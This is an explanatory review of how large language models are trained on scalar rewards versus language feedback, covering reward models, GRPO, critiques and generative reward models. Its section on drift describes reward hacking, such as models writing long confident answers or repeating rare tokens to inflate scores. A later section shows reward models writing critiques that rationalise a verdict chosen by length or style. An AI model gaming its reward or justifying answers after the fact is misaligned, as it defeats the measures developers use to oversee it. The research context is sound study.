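# Language feedback and scalar rewards in training large language models: what the research shows

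## What are scalar rewards and language feedback?

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, writes working code and behaves acceptably. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a person or a program evaluates them. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make answers like the good ones more likely.

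The training procedure usually receives the evaluation of each answer as a single number, called a *scalar reward*. *Language feedback* is feedback in words from a person, another model or a tool such as a code interpreter. Researchers increasingly train models on language feedback, either instead of scalar rewards or alongside them. Most of these methods reuse techniques developed for scalar rewards, so they are hard to follow without knowing those techniques.

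### The policy and its tokens

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling one token after another yields an answer y, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

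The symbol π stands for the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained. The training procedure makes an answer more likely by changing the model's weights to raise the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

In textbook reinforcement learning, rewards can arrive after every action. For example, a thermostat learning to heat a room might earn a point for each moment the temperature is near the target. The standard set-up for language models instead treats the whole answer as one action, however many tokens it has, and gives it one reward (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

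### Rewards from human preferences

Nobody can write a program that checks whether a story is engaging or an explanation is clear. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, established this approach, and Lambert gives approximate figures for its training. OpenAI first trained a base model on 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. It then collected comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on them. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the reward model's scores to update the language model's weights.

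*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent NVIDIA collection of over 40,000 comparisons. For each comparison, three to five annotators read two answers to the same prompt and graded the difference on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Each annotator also wrote a sentence or two of justification. The researchers averaged the three grades that agreed most closely and rounded the result. A conventional reward model trains only on that preference, so it doesn't use the language feedback in the written justifications.

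To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of contests between pairs. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 that a person prefers A. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, so a score has no meaning by itself.

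The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Training minimises the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

over all the comparisons. If the annotators did prefer A, the loss in the example is about 0.37. If they preferred B, it is about 1.17, and the update pushes the two scores more strongly towards the opposite order. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe the outcome as a compression of many dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, coherence, politeness and length, into a single scalar. What that compression loses is one side of the matter. The other is price: scoring an answer this way costs about as much computation as generating one token, while a *generative reward model*, which writes an evaluation before it gives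 its score, may generate hundreds.

### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer. It can compare the final result of a calculation with a known solution, or run the model's code against unit tests. This check produces a *verifiable reward*, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, without a reward model.

Take a small programming task, adapted from an example in Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The model has to write a Python function that returns the whole numbers from 1 up to but not including n. It answers:

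```
def numbers_up_to_n(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))
```

Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so `range(1, n)` would have been correct, and the `+ 1` adds n to the list. In the original example, the prompt asks only for all numbers from 1 to n, and the request to leave n out first appears in the feedback. When a unit test calls the function with n = 5, it should return 1, 2, 3, 4. It returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so the reward is 0. Some set-ups give partial credit for the share of tests passed. With tests at n = 0, 1, 5 and 10, the faulty function would get a reward of 0.25, because it passes only the n = 0 test, where the correct version also returns an empty list.

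A reward of 0 or 1 does not yet tell the training procedure how to change the weights. It needs an *advantage*, a measure of how much better the answer did than some baseline. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a reward r, and the advantage of answer i is

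Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of four answers passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the successful answer and lowers that of every token in the failures, in proportion to the advantage, and a clipping rule limits how far one batch can move them.

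Some versions leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would give 0.75 and −0.25 here. According to Lambert, dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong. Leaving out the division removes that distortion but also reduces the weight on hard problems that only one attempt in the group solved, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

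GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. In the faulty function, the update therefore lowers the probability of `def`, `return` and `range` as well as `+ 1`, although only `+ 1` is wrong. GRPO relies on successful answers that contain `def` and `return` to offset this. When all answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as Hübotter and colleagues point out, learning stalls. This happens most often on problems that the model cannot yet solve.

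GRPO works with any numerical reward, whether it comes from a unit test, a Bradley-Terry model or a language model that grades the answer. Many methods that start from language feedback therefore still turn it into a number and use the formula above.

### Drift and reward hacking

Training on a reward can move a model far from its starting point, which developers usually want to limit. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. When training from human preferences, developers commonly subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, so that training favours a large change in behaviour only if it raises the reward by more than this penalty.

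Caution is needed because of *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises but the quality that the developers wanted to measure stays the same or falls. Lambert, who calls the problem over-optimisation, mentions models that learned to write long, confident answers because a reward model scored them highly, and models that repeated rare tokens which happened to raise the score. In the programming task, if the only test used n = 5, a function that always returned 1, 2, 3, 4 would receive the full reward.

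An overfitted model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task, whereas a model that hacks its reward may keep scoring well on new prompts because the reward itself is flawed. Anthropic researchers showed such a flaw in 2022 by splitting a set of human preferences in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

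### The same failure in words

Feedback on the faulty function can take several forms:

| Form | Feedback on the function | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 0 | A unit test |
| Rubric verdict | "Returns whole numbers starting at 1": met. "Stops before n": not met. | A language model with a list of criteria |
| Interpreter message | Wrong answer. Input: 5. Output: [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Expected: [1, 2, 3, 4]. | The program that runs the code |
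| Critique | "Don't include n." | A person or a language model |

The 0 alone could mean a syntax error, a misread task or an endless loop. A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, and grading against it at least shows which requirement the answer missed. Rubrics also work for tasks that no unit test covers. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten items range from a hard rule requiring exactly five artefacts to softer principles about clear and engaging language. A *judge* is any language model that evaluates answers in words, numbers or both, including one that applies a rubric.

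The interpreter message records what happened when the code ran, and the reader has to work out the cause. This is easy enough when a list is one number too long, but it can be much harder. For example, a sample message from Hübotter and colleagues shows a division by zero in line 73 and the input that triggered it, though the actual mistake may be many lines earlier.

A *critique* is language feedback on what is right or wrong in a particular answer. For example, "Don't include n" gives the correction directly in three words. A critique is only as good as its author. Some developers train a model, called a *critic*, specifically to write critiques that help find or correct errors.

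### Where the words become numbers

Training adjusts a model's weights through numerical calculations, so every method that trains on language feedback has to convert the words into numbers at some point. The methods differ in when they do this.

Many methods convert language feedback into a score before they train the policy. With a rubric, a judge checks the answer against each item, a program adds up the verdicts, and GRPO receives one number, just as it would from a unit test. Generative reward models also belong here, as long as only their score is used to train the policy. The better-known half of Constitutional AI, the method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, works this way too. A language model reads two answers together with a written principle and picks the better one. These choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model, which then gives the policy only a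 score, without the principle or any reasoning about it.

Other methods use the feedback to identify which part of the answer it concerns, then give different parts different numbers. For example, "Don't include n" applies almost only to the `+ 1`, so those tokens could receive a negative advantage while the rest of the function receives none. An established, related method trains a *process reward model* on labels for the individual steps in a chain of reasoning, typically 1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect.

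Feedback can also stay in words until the training loss is computed. In the method of Hübotter and colleagues, the model first writes its function without feedback. It then rereads the function with the comment "Don't include n" in its prompt, and the procedure records the probability it now gives each token. In a test with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, most probabilities hardly changed, and the clear drops were at the mistake. The loss is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the comment, and training moves the predictions made without it towards those made with it. Nobody has to grade the comment or turn it into a score beforehand. The method is still close to using token-level rewards, since Hübotter and colleagues also show that their update has the same mathematical form as one that gives every token its own advantage.

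*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies a wider range of methods by when language takes effect. Language may define the task, guide the model's reasoning during use, or change the weights in training. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own output, and Reflexion, which stores written feedback on earlier attempts for use in later ones, leave the weights unchanged. They are precursors of the training methods, which use similar loops of answer, criticism and revision to make lasting changes to the model.

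Tayal and colleagues place methods that do change the weights on a "compression spectrum", ordered by how much of the language each method keeps. Feedback-conditioned modelling keeps the most, because it trains on the input, the critique and the revised answer together. Self-improvement comes next. The model writes many candidates, uses feedback to filter them, and trains on the ones that pass. Process supervision reduces the feedback to a score for each step, and preference shaping reduces a comparison of two answers to a single scalar.

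Most of these four categories can be sorted by where they convert words into numbers. Preference shaping converts them before the reward, process supervision spreads scores over the steps, and feedback-conditioned modelling converts them only in the loss. Self-improvement is harder to place, because its filter reduces the feedback to "keep" or "discard" but the model still trains on the full text. Constitutional AI, which Tayal and colleagues place under self-improvement, belongs at more than one point on the spectrum, because it uses AI comparisons and also trains the model on answers revised according to written principles. Rubric rewards and self-distillation, which includes the method of Hübotter and colleagues, have no category of their own. A rubric total fits most naturally with preference shaping, and self-distillation with feedback-conditioned modelling.

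Feedback near the full end of the spectrum is not necessarily better. Tayal and colleagues think that the ease of collecting scalar judgements from language models increasingly justifies the loss of detail, and they warn that a model trained on complete critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. If the programming task had required n to be in the list, a mistaken "Don't include n" would have pushed the model towards replacing a correct function with a faulty one, while the unit test would still have returned 1 for the correct function.

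## What does a single score leave out?

A scalar reward can fail to describe what developers want from an answer. Even when it describes the goal correctly, it may give the model little help in reaching it. For example, a unit test may define a correct function exactly, but a programmer told only that the test failed could take a long time to find a stray `+ 1`.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, raise three objections to scalar rewards. First, a score loses information. A judge might find one answer redundant but correct and another compact but full of typos, and give both 0.8. Training then treats them alike, although the first needs cutting and the second needs proofreading. Second, users' comments are often mixed or uncertain, and any number for "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" is somewhat arbitrary. Third, rewards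 are hard to keep on one scale when a model trains on several kinds of task, because positive feedback is much easier to get on a simple maths problem than on a difficult coding task.

GRPO solves part of the scale problem. In the version that divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0 and 10 produce the same update as rewards of 0 and 1. It can't correct for difficulty, though, because a prompt produces no update when every answer fails. Ambiguity seems a weaker argument for language feedback, because a model that trains directly on "maybe try again?" still has to interpret the remark, and its interpretation may be no better than a judge's. Other researchers have tried to quantify the remaining objection, the loss of information.

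### How much fits in a score

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, compare the capacity of scores and text in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice among n possible messages carries at most log₂ n bits:

- A score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.
- A number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, carries at most 16 bits.
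- A text of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most 1,024 × log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17,600 bits.

By this count, the text has over 5,000 times the capacity of the 1–10 score and over 1,000 times that of the bfloat16 number. But the count includes every possible string of 1,024 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Ye and colleagues caution that the figure is a theoretical maximum, and that redundant language and imperfect feedback can make the amount of useful supervision much smaller. The 16 bits are also an overestimate, because reward models use only a small part of the available range.

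One of their experiments suggests that capacity explains rather little. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with feedback from the larger Qwen3-4B, and GPT-4o scored the policy's answers to new prompts. In the versions with text, the policy learned to imitate a model that had the text in its prompt.

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.8 |
| One of ten stock instructions, such as "Improve factual accuracy" | 66.3 |
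| A score from 1 to 10, used in GRPO | 67.7 |
| The full written assessment | 67.9 |
| The rubric alone, without any comment on the answer | 68.1 |
| General advice drawn from the assessment | 68.6 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the small gain from stock instructions to their low capacity of 3.3 bits, but the 1–10 score has the same capacity and did 1.4 points better. The rubric alone contains no information about the policy's answer, yet it did slightly better than the full assessment. The best text had several thousand times the capacity of the score but did only 0.9 points better.

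More bits can be a disadvantage if most of them are irrelevant. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes this argument about demonstrations, the example answers that a policy learns to imitate. If the policy writes k answers to a prompt and each gets a pass or a fail, the rewards carry at most k bits. Each answer contributes the entropy of the reward, which is one bit at a success rate of 50% but only about 0.08 bits at 1%. All of this information is about success, so over many samples the features of an answer that go with success accumulate in the update and the others cancel out. A demonstration contains far more information, but nothing in it separates the decisive step from incidental wording. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for why reinforcement learning works better than imitation when training can change very few parameters. A critique falls between the two, since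 it usually identifies the fault but surrounds it with other text.

A reward of 0 or 1 is enough for some goals. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated policy that chooses among 200 tokens. When the target divided the tokens into correct and incorrect, training with a 0-or-1 reward led to nearly the same result as training directly on the target probabilities. They then used a target with two smooth peaks and rounded the rewards to five levels. Direct training reproduced the smooth curve, but training with the rounded rewards produced a stepped distribution in which all tokens with the top score were equally likely. Luo and colleagues describe this same loss of detail, which matters most once a policy is good enough for many of its answers to earn the maximum score.

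The comparison favours text because direct training represents language feedback that conveys the target perfectly. A score with more levels would also have smaller steps. Ye and colleagues present the simulation as an intuition, not as proof of a limit on all scalar rewards. Luo and colleagues show that, for verifiable rewards, the ideal policy under their language-based objective reduces to one that maximises a reward of 0 or 1. On such tasks, the argument for language feedback has to be that the model learns faster.

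### When almost every attempt fails

How often GRPO stalls on a group with equal rewards depends on the success rate. If each of N answers passes independently with probability p, the probability of such a group is

p^N + (1 − p)^N

With a success rate of 1% and eight answers per group, about 92% of groups produce no update (almost exactly 0.99⁸). The share falls to 43% at a success rate of 10%, and to below 1% at 50%. Larger groups help but take considerably more computation, and even with 64 answers per group, 53% of groups still produce no update at a 1% success rate. The formula is symmetrical, so 92% of groups of eight also produce no update when the model succeeds 99% of the time. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula with such high success rates in mind, for second attempts that are nearly always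 right because the model has read a critique of its first.

They also describe how a model can get stuck when all failures receive the same score. On puzzles that ask for the shortest path through a grid, a model they trained with ordinary GRPO ended up answering "infeasible" for every grid. In an example from their training with critiques, the model gave the same wrong answer, the critique identified a valid move it had missed, and the second attempt was correct. But the critique also listed every square on the route to the destination, so the model hardly had to solve the puzzle. The critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, while the learner had 8 billion, so some of the extra information in the critiques was a stronger model's knowledge of the solution.

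Song and colleagues go on to prove that rare successes slow learning even without GRPO's comparison within groups. Their analysis makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The model writes one answer to a prompt and receives a reward of 1 or 0.
- All answers come from the original model, as they roughly do at the start of training.
- The log-probability of an answer depends linearly on a set of learned internal features, apart from a normalising term.
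- The update multiplies the reward by the direction that would make the answer more likely, without subtracting a baseline.

Training needs to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward. Consider one component of that direction. Failed answers contribute zero to the estimate, so if the success rate is ε, the average contribution is proportional to ε. The typical size of the fluctuations (the root mean square) is proportional to √ε. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore at most about ε/√ε = √ε. The number of samples for a reliable estimate grows with the inverse square of this ratio, which gives

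number of answers ≈ 1/ε, up to constant factors.

At a success rate of 1%, the model needs on the order of 100 answers just to learn whether one component should go up or down, and at 0.01% it needs on the order of 10,000. Subtracting the average reward would hardly change this, because at a 1% success rate each failure would get a weight of only −0.01.

The second part of the paper's first proposition describes a problem that more samples can't fix. The successful answers may all push the model's internal features in the same few directions and contain almost no signal about the others. If improvement depends on one of those other directions, training on reward alone can plateau for many steps.

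The second proposition concerns a model that also learns to predict the critique of its answer. Song and colleagues show that this extra task moves the model's internal features in the directions that reward leaves out. The result requires two further conditions: the real critiques must differ systematically from the model's predictions in those directions (drift), and the learning signal from the critiques must vary in all of them (coverage). Much of the conclusion is already contained in these conditions, which amount to assuming that the critiques are informative where the rewards are not. The critiques need not be true, so a consistently mistaken critic could also move the features. Song and colleagues state that they do not prove any improvement in reward.

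Their experiments give more direct evidence that the content of feedback matters. In one comparison, they replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the model's previous answer was correct. When the model learned from its revised answers, full critiques worked better than this sentence on logic puzzles and competition mathematics. With ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, however, the critiques made little difference to first attempts at the logic puzzles. Detailed feedback helps little unless the training method carries its content over to answers the model writes without feedback.

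Developers can also make the scores more informative. The 1/ε bound depends on failed answers earning zero. With partial credit, ε becomes the share of answers that earn anything, which may be much larger. The difficulty is choosing partial credit that gives higher scores to answers closer to correct. In the programming task from the previous section, the faulty function passes one of the four tests and earns 0.25. A function that always returns an empty list passes two, at n = 0 and n = 1, and earns 0.5. GRPO would favour this second function, even though the first needs only a two-character correction.

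Another option is to reward different parts of the answer separately. Song and colleagues rightly object that this still reduces the text to numerical signals much like those of ordinary reinforcement learning, but it at least shows where the mistake is.

### Can a number describe every goal?

Researchers were arguing about what a scalar reward can express long before they used one to train language models. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a workshop paper by Skalse and Abate, claimed to disprove this mathematically. Their later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), set out the exact conditions under which a scalar reward can express certain kinds of task.

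Their proofs concern Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. With several objectives, such a reward can express only a fixed weighted sum. It can't express a strict priority, such as considering helpfulness only when two policies are equally safe. It also can't generally express aversion to risk, such as preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. If one reward has to work in every environment, it can't express goals about what remains possible, such as that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point.

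Whether a reward can express a goal depends partly on what counts as expressing it. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies in the right order, because training rarely finds the best policy and so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. If the reward only has to make one desired policy the best, a Markovian reward always exists, provided that the policy always does the same thing in the same situation. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that no Markovian reward can express some goals, but it provides efficient algorithms that check whether one exists for a given goal and, if so, construct it.

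These objections are somewhat weaker for language models, because the reward usually covers the whole answer. Skalse and Abate acknowledge an exception to their result on risk for environments where no two histories lead to the same state, which is true of writing text. A developer can therefore transform the final score in any way, including one that penalises bad answers heavily. Similarly, a judge can give each answer the lower of its marks for accuracy and clarity, which is not a weighted sum.

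A fixed score for each answer still can't capture goals that depend on averages over many answers, such as maximising the lower of a policy's average marks for accuracy and clarity. Suppose half of the policy's answers are accurate but unclear and the other half are clear but inaccurate, with each criterion marked 1 or 0. The policy averages 0.5 on both criteria, but the lower of the two marks is 0 for every answer.

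*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies what the hypothesis assumes, without accepting or rejecting it. A Markovian reward exists if and only if a person's preferences obey five axioms. If the reward may depend on the whole history, as when a reward model scores a complete answer, four standard axioms of rational choice are enough. Strict limits, such as a minimum average level of safety, can violate two of these four. Another, completeness, requires the person to prefer one of any two options or judge them equal. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the hypothesis must deny that goals can be incomparable or incommensurable.

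The two answers that both scored 0.8 may be such a case. A reader might have no settled view on whether redundancy is worse than typos, which differs from finding the answers equally good. Language feedback can keep such qualities apart, but so can several numerical rewards. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues for a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective. It replies to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who hold that one scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Skalse and Abate also point to algorithms that handle several rewards at once. Separate marks for accuracy, concision and spelling would distinguish the two answers without a written critique, although they wouldn't show the model which sentence to cut.

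## Does writing a critique first make a reward model more accurate?

Scoring accuracy, concision and spelling separately requires developers to choose those qualities in advance. A generative reward model can instead write about whatever matters in a particular answer before scoring it. The policy usually still receives only the score, so the critique helps in training only if it makes the score more accurate.

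### From critique to score

Suppose a generative reward model has to assess the faulty Python function from the first section, which includes n in its list when it should stop before n. The evaluation takes four steps:

1. The model reads the task, the function and an instruction to assess it.
2. It samples a critique one token at a time, for example "The `+ 1` wrongly adds n to the list."
3. It continues with a score, such as 2 out of 10. If it is comparing two answers, it may give a verdict instead, such as "A is better".
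4. A program extracts the score or verdict and turns it into a reward for GRPO. The critique goes no further.

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, write this process as a product of two probabilities:

p(c, s | x, y) = p(c | x, y) × p(s | x, y, c)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, c the critique and s the score. The first factor is the probability of the critique, and the second is the probability of the score given that critique. The score therefore depends on which critique the model writes. Suppose 70% of its critiques mention the stray `+ 1` and lead to a score of 2, while the rest lead to a 9. The function's average score is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1. If a correct function always gets a 9, a single evaluation rates the two functions equal 30% of the time, but the average of eight evaluations does so less than 0.01% of the time. Repeating the evaluation doesn't help with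 a Bradley-Terry model, which gives the same score every time, or with a generative model whose critiques never mention the mistake.

Developers now mostly train generative reward models by reinforcement learning on human preferences. The reward model writes a critique and a verdict, receives a reward if the verdict matches the human choice, and GRPO updates its weights. It provides rewards for the policy only after this training.

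Two early designs appeared in 2024. GenRM's reward was the probability of a particular token, such as the one naming the preferred answer. Critique-out-Loud wrote a critique, then computed a score from it with a scalar output layer like that of a Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, call the Critique-out-Loud design semi-scalar, to distinguish it from scalar models and from fully generative ones, whose score is part of the text. They also distinguish pointwise scoring, which gives each answer its own score, from pairwise scoring, which picks the better of two answers.

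### DeepSeek-GRM and voting

Liu and colleagues' model, DeepSeek-GRM, is generative and pointwise. It writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the answers by those principles, and then scores each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10. Song, Xie and colleagues list it among the pairwise models, perhaps because it can read several answers together. Their own model, IRPM, reads one answer at a time.

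DeepSeek-GRM learned first from sampled critiques that had led to correct scores. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it earned 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. For voting, it evaluates the same answers several times and adds up the scores. Liu and colleagues compared it with other designs that they trained on the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, with all compatible data:

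| Reward model | Average accuracy on four test sets (%) |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.6 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one random sample | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, always choosing the most probable token | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 8 votes | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 votes | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report a gain of 3.1 points from 32 votes over the single random sample. The gain over the most probable output, which also takes only one evaluation, is 1.1 points. The last row adds a second reward model, also scalar, that discards the less reliable half of the critiques.

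Eight votes improved Critique-out-Loud by only 0.3 points. Its scores hardly changed from sample to sample, even though its critiques changed a lot. In the formula, the second factor barely depended on c, which means the critiques had little effect on the scores.

The averages also combine opposite results. On RMB, a broad test of preferences, DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0 without voting and the Bradley-Terry model scored 57.9. On a set of problems with known answers, the Bradley-Terry model scored 66.7 and DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8, rising only to 63.2 with filtered votes.

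### Comparisons on the same data

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained both kinds of reward model on its human comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Generative training from the same model was unsuccessful, so the generative model started from a related 49-billion-parameter reasoning model, which generates long reasoning before it answers. The paper concluded that the generative approach needs a reasoning model as its base. The results below are for models trained on all the data, without voting. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors and ignores style, and JudgeBench tests whether it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

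| Test | Bradley-Terry (%) | Generative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: chat | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| RM-Bench: maths | 82.7 | 91.4 |
| RM-Bench: code | 66.1 | 75.0 |
| RM-Bench: safety | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench: overall | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench: overall | 68.9 | 75.1 |

On RM-Bench, the generative models' whole advantage came from maths and code, where a model can work through the problem and check the result. Reasoning models are especially good at this, so the difference in base models may explain much of the gap. The gap also shrinks when the best models of each kind are compared. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on the multilingual data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, while its generative counterpart scored 84.2%, or 85.5% with 32 votes.

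The starting model doesn't always have to be a reasoning model. DeepSeek-GRM started from an ordinary instruction-following model, and Song, Xie and colleagues raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four benchmarks from 40.1% to 64.8%. NVIDIA's failure may therefore be due more to its training recipe than to its starting model.

Song, Xie and colleagues also kept the base model the same, training three reward models from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 comparisons from NVIDIA's collection. The Bradley-Terry model averaged 71.6% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the pairwise generative model 77.7% and the pointwise generative model 77.1%. This is the best-controlled evidence here that generative models can learn more from the same preferences. But without this training, Qwen3-32B already averaged about 72.9% when it thought before giving a score. Much of the lead over the Bradley-Terry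 model therefore came from an ability that the base model already had and that a scalar output layer doesn't use.

An 8-billion-parameter version trained to write only the score averaged 71.6%, compared with 74.0% for the version that also wrote critiques. Writing critiques therefore added 2.4 percentage points, less than half the gap between the Bradley-Terry and generative models at the larger size.

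### Results on RewardBench 2

Public leaderboards compare models with different bases and training data, so they show how well the available models perform but not which design is better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored highest at 84.1%. A 72-billion-parameter judge followed at 82.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that was only prompted to judge, reached 79.5%. Gemini was much better than Skywork at maths (89.8% to 77.6%) and much worse at spotting answers that strayed from the question (80.5% to 98.4%).

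All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a paper from Alibaba, later reported 83.4% for GPT-5 on the same benchmark. Its GPT-5 result shouldn't be ranked with the earlier scores, because it reported 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, eight points below the official figure. GPT-5 had the highest average across the paper's seven benchmarks, 74.6%, without any special training as a reward model.

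The team concluded that generative reward models improve more with size than scalar ones do. Its generative models improved from 63.4% at 7 billion parameters to 73.0% at 32 billion, while the best scalar models tested scored 68.7% at 8 billion and 71.8% at 70 billion. (The paper gives 64.8% for the 7-billion model, but that model's seven scores average 63.4%.) The scalar models came from different developers, so differences in data could also explain their smaller improvement.

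In November 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that their 8-billion-parameter generative model averaged 81.5% across RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, slightly above the 80.6% of the best scalar model in their table. The table doesn't include NVIDIA's much larger Bradley-Terry model, which scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, well above the generative model's 75.7%.

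### How a bad critique can lead to the right verdict

A comparison of two answers has only two possible verdicts, so a reward model that guesses is right half the time. If GRPO training rewards only the verdict, the update makes every token of an evaluation that reached the right one more likely, including the tokens of a poor critique. This is less of a problem in maths, where invalid reasoning rarely produces the right number.

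The Alibaba team gives an example with two answers on the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model correctly prefers the first, but praises its structure and calls both answers factually correct. The human annotator had rejected the second for its historical errors.

To find out how common this is, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare critiques with the annotators' written justifications in NVIDIA's collection. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the annotator's main points well enough, so a valid objection that the annotator never mentioned could count as a flaw.

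Song, Xie and colleagues report better results for IRPM. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet judged 96% of its critiques factually correct and 86% causally relevant to the score. But the Alibaba team found language models unreliable at judging critiques without a human critique for comparison. On 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged critique quality correctly 73% of the time without the human critique and 92% of the time with it. GPT-5 also inferred IRPM's scores from its critiques, and the inferred scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual ones. This shows that the critiques match the scores, but they would also match if IRPM wrote each critique to justify a score it was already likely to give.

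A reward model may lean towards a verdict before it starts to write its critique. Chen and colleagues describe how a model can pick a winner by length or style and then produce judgements that support the choice. They trained a model to list criteria, decide which answer is better on each, and then give an overall verdict. Reinforcement learning on the overall verdict alone raised the accuracy of that verdict, which is the measure developers usually watch, from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of the judgements on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

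Their remedy uses a second model that judges one criterion at a time without seeing the overall verdict. During training, the reward model earns extra reward when its judgement on a criterion agrees with the second model's. Reference lists of criteria also guide it. Together, the extra reward and the reference lists raised accuracy to 65.8% on individual criteria and 76.7% on overall verdicts.

The Alibaba team, in January 2026, used human critiques for the same purpose. The reward for an evaluation is

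- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique doesn't match the human one,
- 1 + λ if both are right, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

GPT-5-mini extracts the main points of both critiques and measures their overlap, which serves as the reward. Human critiques are expensive, so the team also trained a scalar model to predict this reward for comparisons without a human critique, and kept updating it as the critiques changed. Without these predictions, training on a mixture of data with and without human critiques gave worse results than training on verdicts alone.

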